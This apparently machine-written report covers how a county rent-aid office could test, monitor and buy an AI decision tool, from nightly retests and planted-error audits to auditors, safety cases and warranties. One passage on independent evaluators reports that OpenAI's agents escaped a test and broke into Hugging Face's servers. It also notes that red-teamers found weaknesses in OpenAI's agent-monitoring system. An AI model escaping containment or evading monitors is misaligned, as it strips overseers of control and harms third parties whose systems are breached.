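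FDA is still deciding how to handle such changes, and is asking how device makers should detect updates to another company's model and assess their effects. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), possible responses range from recording the change in the maker's own quality records to getting FDA's permission beforehand. A change control plan agreed in advance could cover some of these updates. Covington adds that contracts and technical checks might help makers find out about them.

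Innolitics proposed one such check to FDA in 2024, which was to rerun a fixed test every night. The rent-aid office could do this with 50 old files. It would not need to know the right answers, because it would only compare each night's answers with the previous night's. If an update changes the model's answer on 5% of all files, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 answers will change. If it affects only 1%, the chance is 39%. Repeating the test on later nights adds little chance of detecting a lasting change unless the office rotates the files. The office should run the check for a couple of weeks before relying on it, to learn how many answers vary when nothing has changed.

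The one- or two-year licence that Bergman and colleagues propose is therefore too long if it is the only limit. The county's approval should end on the date of any material change to the configuration. Without such a change, it should still end after a year, because the rules and the applicants change.

### A retest for the rent-aid model

Suppose the vendor announces that it will retire its pinned model in two months and offers the successor for testing. The office has kept the 1,700 randomly selected files from its acceptance test, along with the answers two caseworkers agreed on. It first removes or re-marks any file affected by a change in the rules. Then it runs both versions on the same files, with the same instructions and documents, under halt rules it wrote down beforehand.

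| Old files to rerun | Number | What halts the change |
|---|---|---|
| Random files from the acceptance test | 1,700 | More than ten errors, or clearly more newly wrong files than newly right ones |
| Extra files from small groups, such as self-employed applicants | 300 in each of three groups | Clearly more newly wrong files than newly right ones in any group |
| Files with an imminent court eviction date | 300 | One newly wrong denial |
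| Files that earlier versions got wrong | All of them | The return of a fault the vendor had corrected |

The ten-error limit comes from the original contract test. Comparing the two versions file by file is more sensitive. Most files are easy for both versions and don't help distinguish them, so the office counts only the files on which exactly one version is right. If the versions are equally good, each of these files is as likely to favour one as the other. The office halts the change if the newly wrong files outnumber the newly right ones by a margin that would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. Five to none, seven to one, nine to two and ten to three all meet this threshold.

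Suppose the old version gets three of the 1,700 files wrong. The new version corrects one of them but gets seven others wrong. Its nine errors would still pass the original test, which allowed ten. But if the two versions were equally reliable, the eight files that only one of them gets right would split at least seven to one against the new version only 3.5% of the time, so the office halts the change. At these error rates, wrong decisions would rise from about 35 a year to about 106.

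Staff then read the seven files. If five are from tenants with the same kind of rent book, the vendor may be able to correct its instructions, and the office can test the correction on new files. If the seven have nothing in common, a quick repair is unlikely, and the county has to decide whether to accept 106 wrong decisions a year, given that the old model will soon be unavailable. That number might be acceptable if caseworkers make 400 wrong decisions a year. The halt rule only ensures that someone makes this choice before the switch.

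The office can check that known faults have not returned by running the new version on the files that earlier versions got wrong, but it should not use those files to estimate whether the new version is better. They are in the set because a model failed on them, sometimes by bad luck on a single run, so almost any new run will look like an improvement.

The rules will sometimes raise a false alarm. If the results of the one general comparison and the three for small groups are independent, an update that makes no real difference could trip at least one of them up to about 19% of the time. Each false alarm leads to a few hours of reading. The rules will also often miss a real change. If the true change in error rates matched the example, the comparison on the 1,700 files would detect it only a little more than half the time, so the daily audit of 12 random files has to continue after the switch.

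A halt is simple while the old version is still available, because the vendor can leave it in place. After a silent update, there may be no old version to return to. The office's caseworkers would then decide every file without the model's recommendation until the retest was finished, and recheck the files the model had settled since the last night its answers matched.

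## What changes when the buyer and the users are not experts

A retest like this needs someone who can draw a random sample, write halt rules before seeing the results and tell a real decline from bad luck. The four established regimes all employ such people. The FDA has reviewers who question a device maker's evidence, and civil services have psychologists who link tests to jobs. Banks have validators who challenge a model's developers, and public purchasers have contracting officers who write the requirement and can withhold payment. A nurse or loan officer who uses the tool can rely on these specialists' work.

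The rent-aid office has none of them. It might not even have a vendor, because a supervisor could paste the county's rules into an ordinary chatbot subscription and have recommendations within hours. That supervisor would also write the instructions, decide what counts as a correct answer and judge the results. The office's caseworkers know the rules better than any outside tester, but that doesn't mean they know what to tell a model or will notice a mistake in a fluent summary.

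### Models that did well alone and badly with users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured that difference in medicine in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in written scenarios. Participants chose a service, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

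The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses between August and October 2024.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right service about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

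| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants also passed over correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

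A buyer would not have learned this from the usual tests. The models typically reached the human pass mark on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, yet in several cases they scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

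The participants were not ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or less clearly. But doctors are familiar with the problem of incomplete information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a well-described case the "preformulation gap", which doctors close by taking a history. It cites an older study in which the referral letter and history alone led to the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. A rent-aid applicant may similarly leave out a court date because nobody has explained that it matters, and a test on complete files would not reveal this problem.

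### Whether newer models need less from their users

All three models in the study are now old. A current model may be better at asking for missing facts and understanding clumsy wording, so its users may need less skill. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. Nobody seems to have published a replication with newer models. A registered trial listed by Syfrah is designed to compare members of the public using the Chinese model DeepSeek with others using a search engine.

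Some users benefit greatly. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Most were about four years into their studies, so they probably knew which details mattered. But training does not guarantee a benefit. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone.

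Newer models also still make serious mistakes that users did not cause. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers and was the most consistent, but all three models sometimes understated how urgent a case was.

Newer models have plausibly reduced the loss from incomplete information, since a model can learn to ask better questions. They may have done less for users who can't tell which suggestion to believe. The county could test this on its own product by asking five new caseworkers and five experienced ones to decide the same 60 files with the model's help, with a page missing from some of the files. If the new caseworkers do as well as the experienced ones, the tool requires little expertise. If they do much worse,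 the office has to train them or restrict who uses the tool.

### How many hospitals test what they buy

Many hospitals have more technical staff than a county benefits office, and they often learn within days whether a prediction was right. Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient's return to hospital. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Only 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias.

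*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their predictive AI models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year, and the share testing all or most for bias rose from 44% to 57%. A further 11% tested some of their models for accuracy, and 15% did not know whether they had tested any.

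These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test AI. About half of the hospitals invited responded, usually through the chief information officer. Nobody checked the quality of the tests, so a hospital that looked at 50 records would count the same as one that analysed 50,000.

Hospitals with fewer resources test AI less. Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems were more likely to test for accuracy and bias. Paige Nong told the University of Minnesota that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients. Generative AI may spread in a similar way. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, the hospitals with the most robust testing tended to adopt it more cautiously. Comparable national figures for cities and counties are hard to find, but the rent-aid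 office is probably more like a small independent hospital than a large teaching one.

Epic's sepsis model is the standard example of what local testing can reveal. Epic, a major supplier of hospital records software, sold the model to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported ranking power of 76% to 83%. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* recounts that outside researchers measured 63% in 2021. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's advantage over chance was at most half of what Epic had reported.

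That result is five years old and is weak evidence about Epic's current products. But a hospital could have used its own past records to find the shortfall before showing nurses any alerts, if it had someone who knew how to do the analysis.

### AI tutors in four settings

A good local test of accuracy still doesn't show whether people will use a tool well. Schools and universities, for example, have recently run several trials of AI tutors, with results ranging from a large gain to a substantial loss.

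In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) assigned half of 48 maths classrooms to use Gemini for part of their lessons. Teachers planned each session, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs and led a class discussion afterwards. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) tested Khan Academy's maths exercises together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which pupils could consult during daily remedial sessions. Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* gave students in some course sections at a US university access to an AI tutor built into the course. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes.

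| Trial | Scale | Measure | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils, eight weeks | Maths test by an outside firm | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | 18 schools, two years | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| One US university | 2,379 students, 30 instructors | Final grades | −0.37 among sections of the same course |
| 19 universities | Classes in 19 institutions | Mostly supervised written exams | +0.32 |

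In Sierra Leone, the gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The effects are not directly comparable because the trials differed in students, subjects, measures and the teaching the control groups received. Control pupils in Tennessee often used other maths software, while those in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons. Final grades can also include credit for taking part, and participation in the university's online learning system fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

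Chance may also explain part of the spread. The plausible range for the Sierra Leone result is 0.03 to 0.49, which includes the Tennessee estimates. The loss across all courses at the single university was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Even so, the trials suggest that how people use a tutor matters a lot. In Tennessee, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in just 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains were similar to those from the same exercises without AI. A more capable tutor would not have helped pupils who never asked it anything. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the tutor into the lesson, and 69% of pupils used it for at least the 12 hours requested.

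The user's skill may also matter. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial that gave teachers an AI assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and those whose teachers were already weaker also scored lower on final exams.

A school district that sees the Sierra Leone result in a sales brochure should therefore ask whether its teachers would run the same kind of lesson. The result also comes from two models, because Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. For the rent-aid office, a good result from a county where caseworkers open every attachment would be weak evidence of how well the AI would work in a county where they read only the summary.

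### Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

Vendors and officials often respond to gaps in the evidence by promising that a person will check every output. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this kind of checking on questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance exam. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every answer. People who also saw explanations written by a language model did best, at 72.5%, but they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

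A simple formula shows when review helps. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and reviewers keep a share *k* of its right answers and correct a share *c* of its wrong ones, the final accuracy is

*ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

In the best group, reviewers kept 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones. Since 60% of the answers were right to begin with, their accuracy was 0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475, or 72.5%. If caseworkers behaved the same way with a rent-aid model that is right on 95% of files, they would correct 475 of its 1,000 wrong recommendations a year but overturn about 2,050 right ones, and accuracy would fall to 87%.

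Caseworkers know their own rules and would probably overturn far fewer correct recommendations than people answering exam questions do. But if they catch 47.5% of the model's errors, review improves accuracy only if they overturn fewer than 2.5% of its correct recommendations. This limit gets lower as the model gets more accurate.

Explanations probably helped in the experiment because readers could follow the argument and see where it went wrong. That works when the flaw is visible in the explanation. If the rent-aid model overlooks a landlord's letter, its explanation won't mention the letter either, and only a caseworker who opens the file will find it. Reviewers are therefore most likely to catch errors when they compare the output with something that did not come from the model, such as the original documents, a phone call or a decision they made before seeing the recommendation. They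 also need time to do this and the authority to change the result. Michigan's fraud findings showed that merely assigning a person to the process achieves little.

### Measuring review with planted errors

The number of recommendations that staff overturn doesn't show how many errors they miss. The office can measure that directly by planting errors in the recommendations. Airports similarly test X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags.

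A supervisor would take closed files with agreed answers, change the names and dates, attach wrong recommendations based on mistakes the model has made, and put the files in the ordinary queue. Staff should know that the office plants errors but not which files contain them, and the software must block any letter based on a planted file.

Suppose the office plants 60 errors over six months and caseworkers catch 42 of them. The catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 58% to 80%. If the model errs on 5% of files, it makes 1,000 errors a year, and caseworkers would miss roughly 300 of them, though the number could be from 200 to 420. The office should also use its daily audit of 12 files to count the correct recommendations that caseworkers overturn.

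The test works less well for a very accurate model. At a 5% error rate, caseworkers encounter about 500 real errors in six months, so 60 more will hardly change their habits. At 0.5%, they encounter only about 50, so the planted errors more than double the total. Staff may then become more alert than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high. Planting fewer errors over a longer period reduces this effect but delays the result.

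If caseworkers catch few of the planted errors, the office could hide the model's recommendation until the caseworker has recorded the household's income and arrears, then plant new errors to see whether the catch rate improves. Hiding it reduces the time the model saves, but a caseworker who has already worked out the income is more likely to notice that the model's figure is wrong. If the catch rate stays low, the county should judge the model as though nobody were reviewing its recommendations.

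### Shared tests, locked configurations and limits on use

Small buyers can make up for some of the expertise they lack by testing together. In an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, a researcher named Shah argues that hospitals should insist on shareable procedures for training and evaluating models locally, because a model that works in one place may fail in another. Counties could likewise share a statistician, a guide to marking answers, software for drawing samples and a set of planted errors. Each county would still supply its own files, because it can rely on another county's evidence only if their rules and work are similar enough.

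Pooling files from several counties gives less precision than the total suggests, because files from one county share forms and local rules. If ten counties each tested 300 files and found no errors, 3,000 unrelated files would support an error rate under 0.1%. With a correlation of only 0.01 between errors within a county, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.01, or 3.99, so the files are equivalent to about 750 unrelated ones and support a rate under 0.4%. Each county also needs to check its own 300 results, because a good average could hide one county whose forms the model misreads.

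A group of ten customers also has more bargaining power, so a vendor is more likely to give it test access and notice of changes. The group should pay for the testing so that the statistician doesn't depend on the vendor for work. If every member buys the product that passes, they will all share its remaining errors.

Another remedy is to lock the configuration so that users can't accidentally weaken it. The vendor or the group would control the instructions, and a county could change only certain values, such as the income limit, with an automatic retest after each change. Oreopoulos and Low describe earlier research that supports restricting what users can do. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it, while a version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. However, under a locked configuration,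 a caseworker who notices that the model misreads the lodger rule can't fix the instructions that afternoon, so the county needs a named contact who can make urgent corrections and a deadline for making them.

Locking also can't make people use a tool well. Khanmigo was already set up to coach pupils without giving them answers, but most still rarely asked it for help.

The county can also limit the model to work that its staff can easily check. A caseworker can verify an arrears total against the landlord's statement in a minute, and can see at once whether a page is missing. Checking a judgement about how close a family is to losing its home takes nearly as long as making it, so the office could leave that judgement to caseworkers. It should enforce the limit in the software by removing the model's recommendation from the screen, because a busy caseworker who sees one will be tempted to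 follow it.

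## What a vendor could credibly show

After the county has limited what the tool may do, it still has to decide whose tool to buy. Suppose two vendors bid, and on files like the county's, one tool errs 0.5% of the time and the other 5%. Both vendors call their product accurate, rigorously tested and trusted by other counties, and the county couldn't tell from their brochures which tool makes fewer errors.

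### Hidden quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half of all vendors sell a good tool, worth $200,000 a year to a county, and half sell a poor one worth $50,000. A county that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $125,000. If a good tool costs $150,000 a year to supply, its vendor would lose money at $125,000 and so leaves the market. Counties then realise that only poor tools remain and offer $50,000 at most. They can no longer buy a good tool, although a sale at $175,000 would have benefited both county and vendor.

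Good vendors therefore want to prove their quality, and in 1981 another economist, Sanford Grossman, showed that this could lead every vendor but the worst to disclose it. Suppose five vendors have true error rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, and each can prove its own rate. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 3.1%, so the three vendors with lower rates gain by publishing theirs. Buyers then assume an average of 6% for the other two, so the vendor at 4% publishes as well. Only the vendor at 8% stays silent, and buyers can infer its rate from that.

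This works only if proof is cheap to produce, lies are punishable and buyers know that the vendor has the figure. The last condition often fails with AI vendors. A vendor can plausibly say it has never measured its error rate on rent-aid files, so buyers can learn little from its silence. The county can remove that excuse by requiring every bidder to measure it.

Grossman also considered warranties. A vendor whose tool rarely fails can cheaply promise to pay for every failure, but the same promise would ruin a vendor whose tool fails often. Other evidence is likewise credible when a bad vendor couldn't produce it or would have to spend much more than a good one to do so. High cost alone doesn't make evidence credible, because a $50,000 certificate doesn't help a buyer choose between good and bad vendors if both can buy it.

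As a rough illustration, suppose the county thinks a tool is equally likely to have an error rate of 0.5% or 1%. If 95% of vendors of the better tool and 80% of vendors of the worse one could find three happy customers, three good references raise the chance that the tool is the better one from 50% to 54%. Passing the acceptance test of 1,700 files described earlier raises that chance from 50% to 94%, because the better tool passes 76% of the time and the worse one 5%.

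### Scores, references and certificates

Vendors can supply benchmark scores and the developer's system card at no extra cost. Buyers can use these documents to rule out a weak underlying model, but not to distinguish between two vendors that license the same model. Both vendors will supply the same card, however good or bad their own instructions and document handling are. Customer references are weak evidence for the same reasons that the federal hiring guidelines exclude them as proof of validity.

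Certificates look more rigorous because they involve an outside inspection. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers matters such as who is responsible and how the organisation assesses risk and corrects problems. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls, chiefly over data security. A Type 1 report describes the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months.

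A vendor could hold both and still have a 5% error rate. Its staff might log every complaint, assign it an owner and review it on schedule while the model went on misreading payslips. SOC 2 has an optional part that covers whether systems process data completely and accurately, but the accountant tests the company's controls and does not re-decide rent-aid cases. The county should still ask for a SOC 2 report, since the vendor will hold thousands of families' bank statements.

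Under the European Union's AI Act, a tool that helps a public authority decide who is eligible for essential benefits is high-risk, but the provider normally does the required conformity assessment itself, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Outside bodies have a role mainly in some biometric systems and in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside review. The provider's duties start on 2 December 2027 for benefits tools, so a vendor that advertises full compliance today is describing preparations. Once the duties apply, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The risk of a fine makes a signed declaration somewhat more credible, but how much depends on how often authorities check.

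Newer schemes examine behaviour as well as paperwork. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It combines a review of controls with repeated technical tests for faults such as invented answers, and links the result to insurance. An insurer has a reason to test strictly if it bears enough of the loss from failures itself. But a standard set of tests won't cover the county's July income limit.

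The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026, campaigns for outside audits of leading AI developers but does not conduct them. It has proposed four levels of assurance, from brief testing with restricted access to checks strong enough for rival governments to rely on. The levels are a useful reminder to ask what an auditor could see, since an audit with little access can miss a lot.

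### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor also has to be willing to report bad news, which is difficult if the company it audits can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay. The safeguards looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

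Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
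- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, while plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

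Repeat visits to plants in the old system showed that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below that limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

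The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every treated plant got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could pay its assigned auditor for a good report if there were no repeat visits, and lenient auditors would still attract customers if they weren't assigned at random. They also caution that the result may not hold in other industries. Another laboratory can repeat a pollution reading within days. A similar check is easier to do for a household's income than for its risk of eviction.

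The old audit prices were also suspiciously low. Collecting and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so an auditor charging 24,000 was probably not taking all of them. A vendor's audit would deserve the same suspicion if its price were lower than the cost of reading the files.

A group of counties could copy most of this design. Each vendor would pay a fixed fee into a pool, the group would assign the auditor, and a second reader would recheck a random fifth of the auditor's files. If the auditor had approved 17 wrong decisions in 1,700 files, the recheck would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

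### Independent evaluators and the dispute at OpenAI

No such pool pays for audits of the companies that make general-purpose models. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents, is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses significant free access to their models. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and sets out a conflict-of-interest policy. Donations avoid dependence on the companies, but they probably can't fund an audit of every product a county might buy.

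An auditor that takes no money from a company may still lack access to its staff and records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company might have limited the independent audit.

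Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not disclose specifics or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

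The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and from one another. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that she had been given this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three deny leaking a story to the press, and they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to narrow or end outside audits.

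Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company may properly dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and the researchers write that internal policies were still developing during the investigation. But auditors rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who don't know what they may say will probably say less. A buyer that commissions an audit can reduce this problem with a contract that specifies whom the auditor may speak to and about what, and forbids the vendor from punishing staff for answering.

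OpenAI continued its work with METR, and on 16 November named it, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first "embedded assessors", whose staff work inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

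Critics compared the programme with chief executive Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's commitment.

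Limited audits can still find real faults. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses, METR reported in October. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a buyer who relies on published reports will learn of it late.

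None of this work measures how often a model wrongly refuses rent aid. The county can treat a developer's openness to auditors as a sign that the developer would also admit other problems, but the county needs separate evidence about its own files.

### Hidden cases, logs and safety cases

The most direct evidence is still the acceptance test on the county's own hidden cases. A tool that errs 5% of the time would make about 85 errors in 1,700 files, so it has practically no chance of staying within the ten allowed. A vendor may have a good reason to refuse such a test, such as having been graded before against a careless answer key. If it still refuses after the county offers to let it dispute individual answers, the county can draw Grossman's conclusion about sellers who stay silent and assume the tool is unreliable.

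The test covers one version on one date. To help the county assess the tool after that, the vendor can provide an incident log of known failures and their fixes, and a change log of new versions and settings. A vendor can easily falsify either log by leaving entries out. An empty incident log may mean that the tool is excellent or that the vendor records nothing, so a vendor that reports 30 well-explained incidents may be the better company.

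The county can check a vendor's log against the errors the county itself reported. If it reported ten last year and only six are in the log, the vendor probably leaves out many other customers' reports too. Vendors may resist showing raw records, as the largest developers do. After the July incidents, Representative Casar's office (2026) asked OpenAI for its logs and later complained that the company, instead of releasing them, had pointed to its own accounts and to outside assessments. Such logs may contain details that would help other attackers, but a trusted auditor could read them in private.

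A *safety case* puts the separate pieces of evidence together. It is a structured argument, with evidence for every step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft have used safety cases for decades. The vendor's main claim to the county might be that the tool, as caseworkers use it, will wrongly deny fewer than 1% of applicants. Supporting it would require several narrower claims:

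1. The configuration passed a test on files like the county's.
2. The test files had correct answers.
3. Updates can't reach the office without a retest.
4. Caseworkers read every file with a court date before they see a recommendation.
5. Staff will notice and report a sudden rise in errors.

Setting out the argument this way exposes gaps that certificates can hide. The vendor may have excellent evidence for the first claim but none for the fourth, which depends on the county. This layout also shows how small doubts add up. A reader who is 95% sure of each of five independent claims should be only 77% sure that all five are true.

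The danger of a safety case is that its writer may start by assuming the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died, although a contractor had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. An official review in 2009 found that the document missed the key dangers, left about 40% of the hazards it identified "open", and became a paperwork exercise because everyone assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe. A county that asks for a safety case should therefore also pay someone to argue that the tool is unsafe. A good choice would be a former caseworker, given a day to look for ways the tool could wrongly refuse a family.

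### A confidential file on the underlying model

A vendor that builds on another company's model may be unable to complete such an argument. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the underlying model can affect when a product refuses a request, how it formats its output and which version is running, but that the device maker may have little access to proprietary information about that model.

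In its August discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked whether a master file could help. The model's developer would voluntarily send confidential information to the agency, and device makers could refer to it in their own submissions without seeing it. The file might cover training methods, known limitations, safety measures and healthcare tests, according to HLTH (2026), and one file could serve many products. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compares it to an existing arrangement for drugs, where a gel capsule maker can tell the FDA the capsule's ingredients without revealing them to the drug company that buys the capsules.

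Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that filing would not authorise the model, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. That limit is sensible because a language model does something different in each product, unlike a capsule, which serves much the same purpose in every drug.

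The file could at least settle basic questions about what a product contains. After the discussion paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Yet UpDoc says its cleared insulin app uses patient-facing language models. The agency may count only what its review covered, but a hospital can't tell from the two statements whether that explains the difference.

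No agency exists to receive such a file for rent aid. A group of counties could hire an auditor to read the developer's documents under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether they contradict the vendor's claims. The counties would depend on the auditor's skill and honesty, so they should choose and pay the auditor themselves.

### Warranties, liability caps and insurance

Buyers can also use a warranty to tell good vendors from bad ones, but a low liability cap makes it much less useful for this. Suppose the county's daily audit covers 3,000 files a year and the vendor promises $2,000 for every wrong decision the audit finds.

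| Vendor's maximum payment per year | Expected payment at 0.5% errors | Expected payment at 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| $150,000, the annual fee | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| $30,000, a fifth of the fee | $27,000 | $30,000 |

Without a cap, the promise costs the poor vendor ten times as much as the good one, but the lowest cap makes the cost about the same for both, so either could offer it. The county should pay more attention to the cap than to the wording of the promise. It should also expect a careful vendor to ask for some protection, because a county that changed its rules without notice could create errors and then charge the vendor for them.

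The vendor may have no one to share the loss with. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have generally limited liability to about twelve months' fees. If the vendor spends 50 cents on the model for each of 20,000 files, it could recover at most $10,000 from the model's developer. An unlimited warranty is worth little if the vendor has no money to honor it, and a small vendor that owed $300,000 might close.

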